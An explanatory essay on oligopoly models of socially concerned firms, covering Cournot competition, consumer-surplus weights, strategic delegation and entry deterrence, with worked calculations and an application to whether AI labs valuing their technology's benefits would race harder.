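# Socially Concerned Firms in Oligopoly, and Whether AI Labs That Value Their Technology's Benefits Race Harder

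## Oligopoly, consumer surplus and firms that want more than profit

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's choices affect the others' profits. Makers of large passenger aircraft sell in an oligopoly, but a wheat farmer does not, because one farmer's harvest is too small to move the price. Economists usually assume that sellers in an oligopoly want only profit, but some also have other aims. A consumer cooperative exists for its members, and a company's founders may care about their customers' welfare. In a large family of economic models, such a firm competes harder than a pure profit-seeker, selling more and leading its rivals to cut back.

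In 2012 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline set up a unit for the least developed countries and tied the unit's incentives to sales volume instead of profit. Drugs became available there at much lower prices. This helped patients, but the company also hoped to take market share from its competitors. According to *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2017), other drug companies copied the approach and competition grew fierce.

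Several companies that build advanced AI now describe themselves as working for everyone's benefit. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, collects their statements: Google DeepMind wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", OpenAI declares a primary duty to humanity, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation refers to humanity's long-term benefit. If concern for patients can make a drug company compete harder, belief in the benefits of AI might make a lab race harder. Whether it does depends on how rivals react to one another, and a very small market is enough to show how this works.

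### One market, three outcomes

Take a good that costs nothing to produce, and suppose that the price at which a total quantity Q finds buyers is

price = 1 − Q.

Economists call this an inverse demand function because it gives the price for each quantity, whereas an ordinary demand function gives the quantity for each price. The units are arbitrary. The buyers can be pictured as a line of total length 1, each wanting one unit, with those willing to pay the most at the front. Someone at position 0.2 would pay up to 0.8, and someone at position 0.9 only 0.1. To sell to the first 0.6 of the line at a single price, sellers must charge what the last of those buyers will pay, which is 0.4.

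Everyone further forward in the line then pays less than the good is worth to them. The person who would have paid 0.8 pays 0.4 and is 0.4 better off. Consumer surplus is the sum of these gains. Here it is the area of a triangle with base and height Q, so consumer surplus = ½Q². It depends only on the total quantity sold, not on which firms sold it. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus the sellers' profits. Payments cancel out because sellers receive what buyers pay. With no production costs, welfare therefore rises with every additional person who gets the good, until everyone in the line has it.

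A monopolist, the only seller, earns (1 − Q) × Q. Selling slightly more brings in the price, 1 − Q, on each extra unit, but lowers the price on the Q units it already sells. The gain and loss balance when 1 − Q = Q, so the monopolist sells 1/2 at a price of 1/2 and earns 1/4. The other half of the line goes without the good, even though supplying it would cost nothing.

Now add a second seller. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined in 1838 two owners of identical springs who supply the same market and whose costs one can neglect. In what economists now call Cournot competition, firms choose quantities at the same time and the price adjusts to clear the market. If the firms sell q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns (1 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. One more unit brings it the price, 1 − q₁ − q₂, and costs it q₁ through the lower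 price on its existing sales. Setting the two equal gives

q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2.

This is firm 1's best response, the choice that serves it best given what its rival does. Firm 1 ignores the revenue firm 2 loses when firm 1's extra unit lowers the price, so two sellers together produce more than a single seller would.

Firm 2's best response has the same form, so both firms are choosing their best responses only when each sells 1/3. The price is then 1/3, each firm earns 1/9, and consumer surplus is ½ × (2/3)², or 2/9. Neither firm can do better by changing its own quantity alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. The biographical essay *Antoine Cournot* (2020) describes Cournot's solution as an earlier form of Nash's idea. Cournot reached it by tracing a chain of reactions. If firm 1 starts at the monopoly quantity of 1/2, firm 2 responds with 1/4, firm 1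 moves to 3/8, firm 2 moves to 5/16, and so on. Each change is half the size of the one before, and both quantities approach 1/3 (own calculation).

Both owners would earn more if they agreed to split the monopoly quantity, each selling 1/4 and earning 1/8. But if one sells 1/4, the other can earn about 0.14 by selling 3/8, so each has a reason to break the agreement (own calculation). Cournot recognized this and concluded that only a formal engagement could hold the owners to the monopoly price.

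He also found that the price keeps falling as sellers are added. In the market used here, the formulas of Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give each of n profit-seeking firms a quantity of 1/(n + 1), which is also the price. With nine sellers, the price is 0.1. As the number of sellers grows, the market approaches perfect competition, in which no seller can influence the price, the price equals the production cost of zero, and everyone in the line gets the good. The table shows the three outcomes (own calculation from the price equation).

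| | Total output | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Cournot duopoly | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Perfect competition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Going from monopoly to duopoly lowers the sellers' combined profit by 1/36 and raises consumer surplus by 7/72, three and a half times as much. A firm that counts its buyers' gains could therefore want a quite different output from one that doesn't.

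### Rivals that retreat and rivals that fight back

The best response above slopes downward, so when one firm sells an extra unit, the other sells half a unit less. Quantities in this market are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that a more aggressive move by one firm makes its rival less aggressive. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) introduced the term and proposed a test for it. The test is whether competitors gain more or less from a small aggressive step of their own when one firm plays more aggressively, with a higher quantity or a lower price. Here they gain less, because firm 1's return on an extra unit is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂, which falls one for one as q₂ rises.

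Prices often work the opposite way. Suppose two cafés on the same street each have regular customers. If one cuts the price of its coffee, some of the other's customers will switch. The second café then has fewer people paying its old price, so it loses less revenue on them by cutting its price too, and it probably will. Such prices are strategic complements, which means a more aggressive move by one firm makes its rival more aggressive too.

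Bulow and colleagues point out that quantities can be either substitutes or complements, and so can prices, because the shape of demand matters as well as whether firms choose quantities or prices. In their example of quantities that are complements, demand has constant elasticity, so a one per cent change in price always changes sales by the same percentage.

Much of the case for the concerned firm as a formidable competitor rests on this distinction, and the duopoly shows why (own calculation). If firm 1 could commit to selling 0.4 instead of 1/3, and firm 2 knew it, firm 2's best response would be to sell 0.3. The price would be 0.3, and firm 1's profit would rise from 0.111 to 0.12, while firm 2's would fall to 0.09. If firm 2 kept selling 1/3 instead, the price would fall to about 0.267 and firm 1 would earn about 0.107, less than at the start. Firm 1 therefore gains from overproducing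 only because firm 2 sells less in response.

When firms' choices are strategic complements, rivals don't back off from a more aggressive firm. If a café commits to a low price, its neighbour lowers its price too. The argument applies to anything that makes a firm predictably more aggressive, such as a manager paid by volume, a stingy owner who becomes generous, or a sincere wish to serve more people.

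### Putting consumers into the objective

A socially concerned firm is a firm whose objective is profit plus some weight on consumer surplus or another social outcome. In the simplest version, which Planer-Friedrich and Sahm use, the firm chooses its output to maximise

V = profit + θ × consumer surplus.

The concern weight θ is how much the firm values one unit of consumer surplus relative to one unit of profit. At θ = 0, it is the ordinary profit-seeking firm in the table. At θ = 0.5, it would give up to 50 cents of profit to make consumers a dollar better off. A positive θ therefore leads the firm to produce more.

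The consumer surplus in this objective belongs to all buyers in the market, including those who buy from the rival. A firm could instead care only about its own customers. *Strategic (Corporate) Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich, 2020) calls this "customer orientation" and replaces ½Q² with ½q², where q is the firm's own sales. The firm chooses its actions to maximize V, which is separate from the profit it earns. It can increase V and still lose money, so the claim that concern pays has to mean that concern raises profit.

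Planer-Friedrich divides the motives for corporate responsibility, and so the reasons θ might be positive, into altruistic and strategic ones. An altruistic owner cares about buyers. A strategic owner cares only about profit but adopts a positive θ because of its effect on rivals, perhaps by signing a suitable corporate charter or hiring a manager with a known social conscience. Within the model, the motive makes no difference to the rival, which responds to the output that θ implies. Outside the model, the motive may matter a lot, because an owner who adopted θ for profit would want to drop it as soon as it stopped being profitable.

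Charity, by contrast, does not change a company's best output. A company that gives away a tenth of its profit keeps nine tenths, and the output that maximizes the whole also maximizes nine tenths of it, so the company sells the same quantity at the same price. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders promised to donate 80% of their wealth. These commitments are charity. They may reveal something about the people involved, but the donations themselves do not change the company's best output.

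The definition also excludes "green" or ethically made goods that sell at a premium. Some buyers may pay extra for these goods' social features, and the firm faces less competition because its product is different. Planer-Friedrich reports mixed evidence on whether buyers do pay more, from experimental markets in which sellers tied their products to a donation. In the model of V, the goods are identical and buyers don't need to know or care about θ.

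The socially concerned firm most resembles a state-owned firm that maximises total welfare, except that it doesn't count its rivals' profit. If either firm takes one sale from a competitor and the price stays at 1/3, total output and consumer surplus don't change, and 1/3 of profit moves from the competitor to the firm. Total welfare is the same, so the state firm's objective doesn't change, but the socially concerned firm's V rises by 1/3 whatever its θ. The socially concerned firm therefore has the same incentive as a profit-maximising firm to take rivals' sales, and it has a further reason to expand because it values consumer surplus.

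### Whether AI labs fit the definition

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. This legal form requires directors to balance investors' interests against a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects (CNA, *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, 2026). Such a charter closely resembles the way a firm in the model commits to a θ, but no charter gives a value for θ. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing protects directors from liability as long as they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests, and the law requires no independent audit of the mission. OpenAI's certificate requires its board to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. That would give the mission a very high weight in those decisions, but its weight in other decisions is unspecified.

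Sceptics think the labs' stated missions have almost no practical effect. Lévesque argues that the leading companies eventually resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that the 2022 version of OpenAI's mission in its tax filings included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but a later version omits it. This evidence does not show what the people in charge believe. A lab could care about the public and still find, as GlaxoSmithKline may have, that this concern and its commercial plan lead to the same decisions.

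Consumer surplus is also narrower than the benefit of "humanity", because it leaves out people who never buy the product and people it might harm. Under OpenAI's *Charter*, however, the mission would also be fulfilled if OpenAI's work helped others achieve the outcome, which resembles the way V includes the buyers of a rival's goods. A lab that truly valued success no matter who achieved it would be in a different position from one that trusted only itself.

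This raises several questions. How much does a given θ change outputs, prices and profits, and when does the concerned firm earn more than its selfish rival? Does that advantage remain if every firm adopts the same concern, if firms compete on price, or if the product does harm as well as good? Do cooperatives and nonprofit hospitals behave as the models predict? In a race to develop a powerful technology, does an AI lab go faster if it values the technology's benefits, and does it matter whether the lab cares about the technology being developed or about who develops it?

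## What happens when one firm gives weight to consumers

Suppose firm 1 has a positive concern weight θ, while firm 2 still maximizes only profit. Nothing else changes. For now, θ is a given trait of firm 1, like its founder's temperament.

### The concerned firm's best response

Firm 1 chooses q₁ to maximise

V = (1 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁ + θ × ½(q₁ + q₂)².

A profit-seeker would weigh the price that one more unit brings in against the q₁ it loses on its existing sales, and stop there. Firm 1 also notices that everyone who was already buying, from either firm, now pays less. Their combined gain is q₁ + q₂, the number of units whose price has fallen, and firm 1 counts this gain at the rate θ. It therefore expands until

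price + θ × (q₁ + q₂) = q₁.

Solving for q₁ gives the best response that Planer-Friedrich and Sahm derive:

q₁ = [1 − (1 − θ)q₂] / (2 − θ).

With θ = 0 this is the ordinary best response, (1 − q₂)/2.

The buyers' gain from a lower price has two parts. Firm 1's own customers gain q₁, which is exactly the revenue firm 1 gives up, so with θ = 1/3 it counts only two thirds of that loss. Firm 2's customers gain q₂, which comes out of firm 2's revenue. Firm 1 values that gain too but pays nothing for it, so lowering the price is a cheap way for it to do good.

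Gioffré, Tampieri and Villanacci (2021), in *Private versus public companies with strategic CSR* (corporate social responsibility), find the same best response in a market with any number of buyers and a positive production cost. They point out that the line starts higher and slopes more gently than a profit-seeker's. A concerned firm therefore sells more at any given level of rival output, and cuts back less when its rival expands. For θ = 1/3 the line is q₁ = 0.6 − 0.4q₂. If firm 2 stayed out of the market, firm 1 would sell 0.6 instead of 0.5, and for every unit that firm 2 adds, firm 1 cuts 0.4 of a unit instead of 0.5. At θ = 1 the line is flat, and firm 1 sells to everyone whatever its rival does.

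### A worked example

In the Cournot outcome, each firm sells 1/3 and earns 1/9. If firm 1 then acquires a concern weight of 1/3, its best response to firm 2's output of 1/3 rises to about 0.467. If firm 2 kept its output at 1/3, the price would fall to 0.2 and firm 1's profit would fall from 0.111 to 0.093 (own calculation). Firm 1 would be helping buyers at its own expense, which is probably what most people expect of a caring firm.

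But at a price of 0.2, firm 2's last few units bring in less than they take away by lowering the price on its other sales, so it cuts back to 0.267. The price rises a little, firm 1 expands to 0.493, and firm 2 cuts back again. The adjustments end with firm 1 selling 1/2 and firm 2 selling 1/4, at a price of 1/4. At that point, an extra unit from firm 1 brings in 1/4 and gives buyers a gain of 3/4, which firm 1 counts as another 1/4. The total of 1/2 equals the revenue firm 1 would lose through the lower price on its other sales.

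Firm 1 now earns 1/8, up from the 1/9 it earned when it was selfish. That is twice the 1/16 earned by firm 2, which still aims only at profit. Consumer surplus rises from 2/9 to 9/32. Firm 2's profit falls by about 0.049, but consumers gain 0.059 and firm 1 gains 0.014, so total welfare rises (own calculation).

Firm 1 is still not maximising its profit in the usual sense, which takes the rival's output as fixed. With firm 2 selling 1/4, firm 1 could earn about 0.141 by cutting its own output to 3/8. But firm 2 sells only 1/4 because firm 1 sells 1/2. If firm 1 cut its output, firm 2 would expand, firm 1 would cut again, and both would move back towards selling 1/3 and earning 1/9 each, which is less than firm 1 earns by selling 1/2.

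The same numbers appear in an older model in which one firm, known as the Stackelberg leader after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, sets its quantity first and the other adapts. The leader knows that firm 2 will sell (1 − q₁)/2. The price will then also be (1 − q₁)/2, and the leader's profit will be

q₁(1 − q₁)/2.

In both models firm 2 makes its best response, so firm 1's output determines both firms' profits. Firm 1's profit is largest at q₁ = 1/2, where it earns 1/8 and firm 2 earns 1/16. A leader chooses this output because it moves first, while a firm with θ = 1/3 chooses it without moving first because the weight it gives consumers leads it to produce more.

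### How much concern is too much

From the formulas of Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, a concerned firm facing one profit-seeker sells (1 + θ)/(3 − θ), its rival sells (1 − θ)/(3 − θ), and the concerned firm's profit is

(1 − θ²)/(3 − θ)².

This profit is highest at θ = 1/3. The table shows what happens on either side (own calculation from these formulas).

| θ | Concerned firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Concerned firm's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus |
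|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.347 |
| 0.8 | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.008 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The concerned firm earns more than the Cournot 1/9 only when θ is below 0.6. The leader's profit, q₁(1 − q₁)/2, is symmetric around an output of 1/2, so selling 2/3 earns the same as selling 1/3, and the firm sells 2/3 when θ = 0.6. Above that weight, firm 2 has little output left to cut, and firm 1's extra units mostly lower the price. At θ = 1 the price falls to the production cost of zero, firm 2 leaves the market, and firm 1 serves everyone and earns nothing.

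A concerned firm with θ between 0 and 1 always earns more than its rival, because both sell at the same price and it sells more. But it can still earn less than it would have if it had been selfish. A firm with θ = 0.8 makes nine times its rival's profit, but a third less than it would have made without the concern (own calculation). Evidence that responsible firms out-earn their competitors therefore would not show that responsibility had raised their profits.

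When the concerned firm faces several profit-seeking rivals instead of one, giving weight to consumers raises its profit over a wider range of weights. For each extra unit it produces, a single rival cuts output by half a unit, while two rivals together cut output by two thirds of a unit. With two rivals, the weight below which concern is profitable rises from 0.6 to about 0.73, and the most profitable weight rises from 1/3 to 0.4 (own calculation).

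A monopolist that gives weight to consumers always loses profit, because it has no rivals to cut their output when it raises its own. With concern weight θ it sells 1/(2 − θ), so at θ = 1/3 it sells 0.6 at a price of 0.4. Consumer surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.18, while profit falls from 0.25 to 0.24 (own calculation). The loss is small because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Lambertini and Tampieri (2023), in *On the Private and Social Incentives to Adopt Environmentally and Socially Responsible Practices*, find that concern also cannot raise the profit of a monopolist with two products whose production pollutes, unless the government taxes its emissions. With a tax, concern can raise profit because a concerned firm does more research into cleaner production and so pays less tax.

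### What the published models assume

The best-known version of the result comes from Kopel and Brand (2012), in *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*. Two firms compete in quantities. The socially concerned firm maximises profit plus a share of consumer surplus, and the other maximises profit alone. Kopel and Brand also let each owner hire a manager to choose the output. Both owners do so, which gives the profit-maximising firm its own way to change how it competes. The concerned firm still has the larger market share and the higher profit, provided the two firms' unit costs are similar. As the weight on consumer surplus grows, the concerned firm's profit first rises and then falls, and Kopel and Brand conclude that "it pays off to take stakeholder interests into account, but not too much".

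The condition on costs is restrictive, because a socially minded firm might well pay higher wages or buy more expensive materials. In the simple duopoly without managers, suppose that firm 1 has θ = 1/3 and a unit cost of c, while firm 2's unit cost is still zero. Firm 1's output is then 1/2 − ¾c. It earns more than firm 2 only if c is below about 0.095, or just under a tenth of the most any buyer would pay for the good (own calculation). If c is between about 0.095 and 0.22, firm 1 still sells more than firm 2 but earns less.

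Lambertini and Tampieri (2015), in *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly*, place one concerned firm among several profit-seekers in a polluting industry. The concerned firm gives weight to consumer surplus, which leads it to produce more, and to its own share of the pollution, which leads it to produce less. If the market is large enough, the concern for consumers outweighs the concern about pollution, and the firm earns more than its competitors and raises total welfare. The profit result compares the firm with its competitors, so by itself it doesn't show whether the owners would have done better without the concern. Lambertini, Palestini and Tampieri (2016), in *CSR in an asymmetric duopoly with environmental externality*, study two firms that build up capacity over time, and again the concerned firm sells more if the market is large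 enough.

All of this depends on the rival cutting its output, which it always does when the demand curve is a straight line. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that this also holds for a general downward-sloping demand curve under fairly mild conditions. Greater concern for consumers raises the firm's own output and lowers its rival's unless the curve bends so sharply that, for instance, quantities become strategic complements.

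### When every firm cares

The advantage described so far goes to a firm whose competitor cares only about profit. If both firms in the duopoly have a concern weight of 1/3, each sells 3/7 at a price of 1/7. Consumer surplus rises to 0.367, and total welfare reaches 0.490 out of a possible 0.5. Each firm earns only 0.061, a little over half the Cournot profit (own calculation). Firm 2 earned 0.063 when it sought only profit and firm 1 was concerned, so it gains nothing by adopting the same weight, and firm 1 loses half its profit.

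Gioffré and colleagues prove the general pattern by comparing two industries with the same number of firms, one in which every firm seeks only profit and one in which every firm has the same concern weight. In the second industry, output, consumer surplus and welfare are higher, while the price and every firm's profit are lower. The result requires the weight to be below 1/n, where n is the number of firms, and this limit shrinks quickly as firms join. The limit arises because, under Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's price formula, the price in the cost-free market falls to zero when the firms' weights add up to 1, as with one firm at θ = 1 or ten at 0.1 each. A weight that makes one firm more profitable when its rivals have none can therefore eliminate profits when every firm has it.

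The results also depend on who owns the firms. In the comparison above, the owners are entrepreneurs, who bear the lost profit and so have no reason to want an industry of concerned firms, even though society would be better off. Gioffré and colleagues then let the buyers own the shares. Dividends fall when all the firms become concerned, but the buyers gain more from the lower price than they lose in dividends, so they do want such an industry. Concerned firms owned by buyers count dividends as part of their owners' welfare, so an industry of them produces less and yields lower welfare than one owned by entrepreneurs. However, the buyer-owned industry stays profitable at any level of concern.

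A few models break the rule that shared concern lowers profit:

- Fanti and Buccella (2019), in *Corporate social responsibility in a unionised duopoly*, find higher profits under social concern than under pure profit-seeking when a union sets wages centrally and each extra unit takes more labour than the last.
- In *Profitability of Corporate Social Responsibility in Network Industries*, which deals with goods that are worth more to each user the more people have them, the same economists find that a positive level of concern maximises profit if this effect is strong enough.
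- Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that concern raises both firms' profits when their goods are complements, such as printers and ink. Each firm's extra output then helps to sell the other's product, a benefit that a selfish firm would ignore.

In the last of these cases the firms are hardly rivals at all. For identical goods, the plain Cournot result stands.

### Does consumer surplus measure social concern?

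Most people who call a company socially responsible mean that it treats its workers well, pollutes less than the law allows, or refuses to sell to certain customers, not that it values consumer surplus. If the models' definition of concern has little to do with these practices, their result may be true but of little use for understanding responsible companies.

The way a firm's social concern is measured can reverse its effect on output. Breton, Crettez and Hayek (2021), in *Corporate Social Responsibility, Profits, and Welfare in a Duopolistic Market*, start from a 2019 French law that tells companies to take social and environmental issues into account and created a legal status for companies with a mission. The food company Danone adopted that status in 2020, with the mission of bringing "health through food". In their model, a responsible firm produces less because it wants to pollute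 less. Its rival expands, and the responsible firm profits from its stance only if buyers will pay enough extra for it. They note that concern based on consumer surplus usually has the opposite effect on output. Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility*, distinguish three types of firm that could all publish the same sustainability report: those that cut emissions only as far as customers demand it, those that count part of the social cost of emissions themselves, and those that maximise everyone's welfare.

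This also limits what can be learned from the many studies of whether responsible companies make more money. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm review these studies and find positive, negative and neutral results. In these studies, corporate responsibility covers every social or environmental activity beyond what the law requires, and much of it has no obvious effect on how much a firm produces. A neutral average across all these activities is very weak evidence about the profits of a firm that wants more people to have its product.

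Economists who use consumer surplus defend it as a stand-in for non-profit motives in general, and Planer-Friedrich and Sahm cite several papers that treat it this way. The defence works for any motive that makes the firm want to sell more. Suppose firm 1 ignores consumer surplus but values each unit it sells at 1/4 on top of the price, perhaps because it counts patients treated. It will sell 1/2, its rival will sell 1/4, and every other number in the worked example will be the same (own calculation). The defence also works for a firm that cares most about the poorest buyers. Consumer surplus gives these buyers little weight because they can't pay much, but they start buying when the price falls, so such a firm has even more reason to expand. The defence fails for motives that don't favour output and for products that harm people who never buy them.

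A truly social firm should arguably also count the money its rival loses. *The Effect of Strategic Firm Objectives on Competition* (Cracau, 2015) proposes an objective that adds both consumer surplus and competitors' profits to the firm's own profit. If firm 1 gives each a weight of 1/3, it expands less than if it gave that weight to consumer surplus alone, because it no longer counts a transfer from firm 2 to firm 2's customers as a gain. Firm 1 sells 3/7 and firm 2 sells 2/7, for profits of about 0.122 and 0.082 (own calculation). Even though firm 1 cares about firm 2's profit, it still takes some of firm 2's market and earns more than it would if it were selfish.

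## Social concern as a commitment to produce more

So far we have taken firm 1's θ as given. But if caring about consumers can raise profit, an owner who cares only about money has a reason to run a firm that cares. Deciding to sell 1/2 isn't enough, because once firm 2 has cut back to 1/4, firm 1 would earn more by selling 3/8. Firm 2 knows this, so it has no reason to cut back that far. The owner needs someone in charge who will sell 1/2 anyway.

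### Hiring a manager who wants something else

Economists call this strategic delegation, which means giving decisions to a manager with a different objective to change how rivals behave. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, opens with a passage by the game theorist Thomas Schelling about extortionists who use thugs or sadists to collect their money. Victims take a known sadist's threat seriously because he would carry it out even after it had failed to make them pay, when the extortionist might see no point in doing so.

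Vickers then describes a monopolist, firm B, and a potential entrant, firm A. Entry is profitable for A only if B doesn't fight. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so A can safely enter. But if B's owner has left the decision to a manager who likes to fight, A should stay out, and B keeps the monopoly profit. A firm can therefore earn more when its manager isn't trying to maximize profit.

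Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) worked out what happens when every owner can do this. In Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner rewards a manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose quantities. A manager rewarded for revenue ignores part of the production cost and sells more. The rival's manager expects this and sells less.

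This can't be seen in the market used so far, because without costs revenue and profit are equal. Suppose instead that each unit costs 0.2 to make and the price is 1.2 − Q. Two profit-seekers still each sell 1/3 and earn 1/9. With the contracts, under Fershtman and Judd's formulas, both owners reward their managers for revenue alone, and each firm sells 0.4 and earns 0.08 (own calculation).

Fershtman and Judd also show that an owner gains nothing from these contracts if the rival's manager does not react to them. When firms compete on price, they find that owners instead want a manager who competes less aggressively. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* calls the conclusions of this work "rather paradoxical", since owners who want only profit find it convenient to steer their managers away from maximizing it.

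### Two owners choose how much to care

A manager with a social conscience can commit a firm to producing more, just as one with a revenue bonus can. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm model this as a two-stage game. The owners, who want only profit, first choose and publish their firms' concern weights. Each firm then chooses its output to maximise V, knowing both weights.

The way to solve such a game is to start from the end. For any pair of weights, firm 1 will sell

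q₁ = (1 + θ₁ − θ₂) / (3 − θ₁ − θ₂),

and firm 2's output has the same form with the weights swapped. The owner of firm 1 can foresee both outputs, and so picks the weight that makes firm 1's profit largest:

θ₁ = (1 − θ₂)² / (3 − θ₂).

If firm 2 has no concern, this gives θ₁ = 1/3, the most profitable weight in the earlier example. If firm 2's weight is 1/3, firm 1's best weight is only 1/6. Firm 1 then gains less from overproducing, because the price is already lower and a concerned rival cuts its output less in response than a selfish one would. The weights are strategic substitutes, just as the quantities are.

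In the only equilibrium, both owners choose a weight of (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.219. Each firm then sells 0.390 at a price of 0.219 and earns 0.0856, compared with 0.1111 if neither had any concern. The match between price and weight is specific to the two-firm case. The table shows each firm's profit, firm 1's first, if the owners could choose only between this weight and none (own calculation from the same formulas).

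| | Firm 2 has θ = 0 | Firm 2 has θ = 0.219 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 has θ = 0 | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.079, 0.123 |
| Firm 1 has θ = 0.219 | 0.123, 0.079 | 0.086, 0.086 |

Whatever firm 2 does, firm 1 earns more with the concern than without it, and the same is true of firm 2. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both adopt the concern and both earn less than if neither had. Only the owners lose, since consumer surplus rises from 0.222 to 0.305 and total welfare from 0.444 to 0.476 (own calculation). Hamada, in *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms*, also finds that profits are lower and welfare is higher with two concerned firms than with two profit-seeking ones.

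Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give the example of a GlaxoSmithKline unit with incentives tied to volume. This is almost textbook delegation, and according to the table, competitors should copy it, as they did. But the example is only an illustration, because the same events would have followed if GlaxoSmithKline had simply discovered that poor countries were a neglected market.

### More firms, smaller weights

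Planer-Friedrich and Sahm also solve the game for any number of firms. The weight each owner chooses is always positive, but it shrinks toward zero as firms are added. The table gives some values (own calculation from their formulas).

| Number of firms | Weight chosen | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Profit per firm without concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.390 | 0.219 | 0.0856 | 0.1111 |
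| 3 | 0.205 | 0.295 | 0.114 | 0.0337 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.067 | 0.0157 | 0.0400 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.0083 |

When all the firms have weights, each weight has to be smaller the more firms there are, because no owner who wants profit will push the total to 1, where the price reaches zero. A lone concerned firm, by contrast, wants a larger weight when it faces more selfish rivals.

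Owners can lose much of their profit even when each firm's weight is small. The dilemma costs each owner about 23% of its profit with two firms and about 87% with ten (own calculation). As the number of firms grows, each firm's weight shrinks, but the total of the weights rises towards 1, and the total determines the price.

Fershtman and Judd find a similar pattern with revenue contracts. As the number of firms grows without limit, owners again tell their managers to maximise profit. A monopolist does the same because it has no rival to influence. Owners therefore distort managers' incentives only in markets between these extremes, with a few sellers.

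Several empirical studies, however, find more corporate responsibility where competition is stronger, the reverse of what the table shows. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm suggest that firms in crowded markets may use responsibility to drive others out. That is possible, but the explanation was made to fit the finding. These studies' measures, like those in the studies of responsibility and profit, are too broad to test the model.

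### When concern leaves fewer firms

Firms usually have fixed costs, such as a headquarters or a licence, that don't depend on how much they sell. A firm whose profit doesn't cover these costs eventually leaves the market. Because shared concern lowers profits, it can reduce the number of firms a market supports.

In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's example, the fixed cost is between 0.034 and 0.04. Four profit-seeking firms would each earn 0.04 before paying it, and five would each earn only 0.028, so four survive. If the owners choose concern weights, three firms would each earn only 0.0337, so two survive. Those two sell 0.781 in total, slightly less than the 0.8 that four profit-seeking firms would sell, so consumers are worse off. The surviving owners do well, and total welfare rises because the fixed cost is paid twice instead of four times. At a fixed cost of 0.035, total welfare is about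 0.41 instead of 0.34 (own calculation).

Whether consumers lose depends on the fixed cost. At 0.05, the market would support three selfish firms or two concerned ones, but the concerned firms would sell more in total, 0.781 against 0.75. At 0.03, it would support four selfish firms or three concerned ones, and the concerned firms would again sell more, 0.886 against 0.8 (own calculation). So concern can reduce the number of firms without hurting buyers.

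### Keeping a newcomer out

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm then consider Vickers's case of a monopolist facing a possible entrant. The monopolist chooses its weight first. The entrant sees that weight, decides whether to pay an entry cost e and, if it enters, chooses its own weight. Then both choose quantities.

If the monopolist has no concern, the newcomer's best weight is 1/3, and it earns 1/8 minus the entry cost. When entry costs more than 1/8, no newcomer will come, and the monopolist can keep its weight at zero and its price at 1/2. When entry costs less, the monopolist can still keep the newcomer out by adopting a weight of at least

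θ = 1 − 2e − 2√(e(1 + e)).

At an entry cost of 0.05, for instance, the monopolist needs a weight of about 0.44 to keep the newcomer out. It then sells 0.642 and earns 0.230, a little less than the monopoly profit of 0.25 but far more than it could earn with a competitor (own calculation). The lower the entry cost, the more concern it needs to deter entry. Below an entry cost of about 0.0034, it earns more by letting the newcomer in. The monopolist then chooses a weight of 0.479 and the newcomer 0.108, and they earn 0.097 and 0.045 respectively before entry costs.

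A monopolist that uses social concern to keep a newcomer out can leave buyers better or worse off, depending on the entry cost. The comparison is with a market where neither firm has any concern and the newcomer enters whenever it can earn more than the entry cost. If entry costs less than 1/24, the monopolist needs so much concern to deter it that it sells more than two selfish firms would. Between 1/24 and 1/9, it sells less than they would. Between 1/9 and 1/8, two selfish firms could not coexist anyway, and the threat of entry makes the monopolist sell slightly more than it otherwise would. Total welfare is higher than in the selfish market in all three ranges, partly because nobody spends the entry cost.

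Planer-Friedrich and Sahm draw from this the testable prediction that established firms will show more social concern than newcomers. They also predict that when firms' costs differ, the lower-cost producer will choose the larger weight. A firm with a wide margin gives up less profit by expanding.

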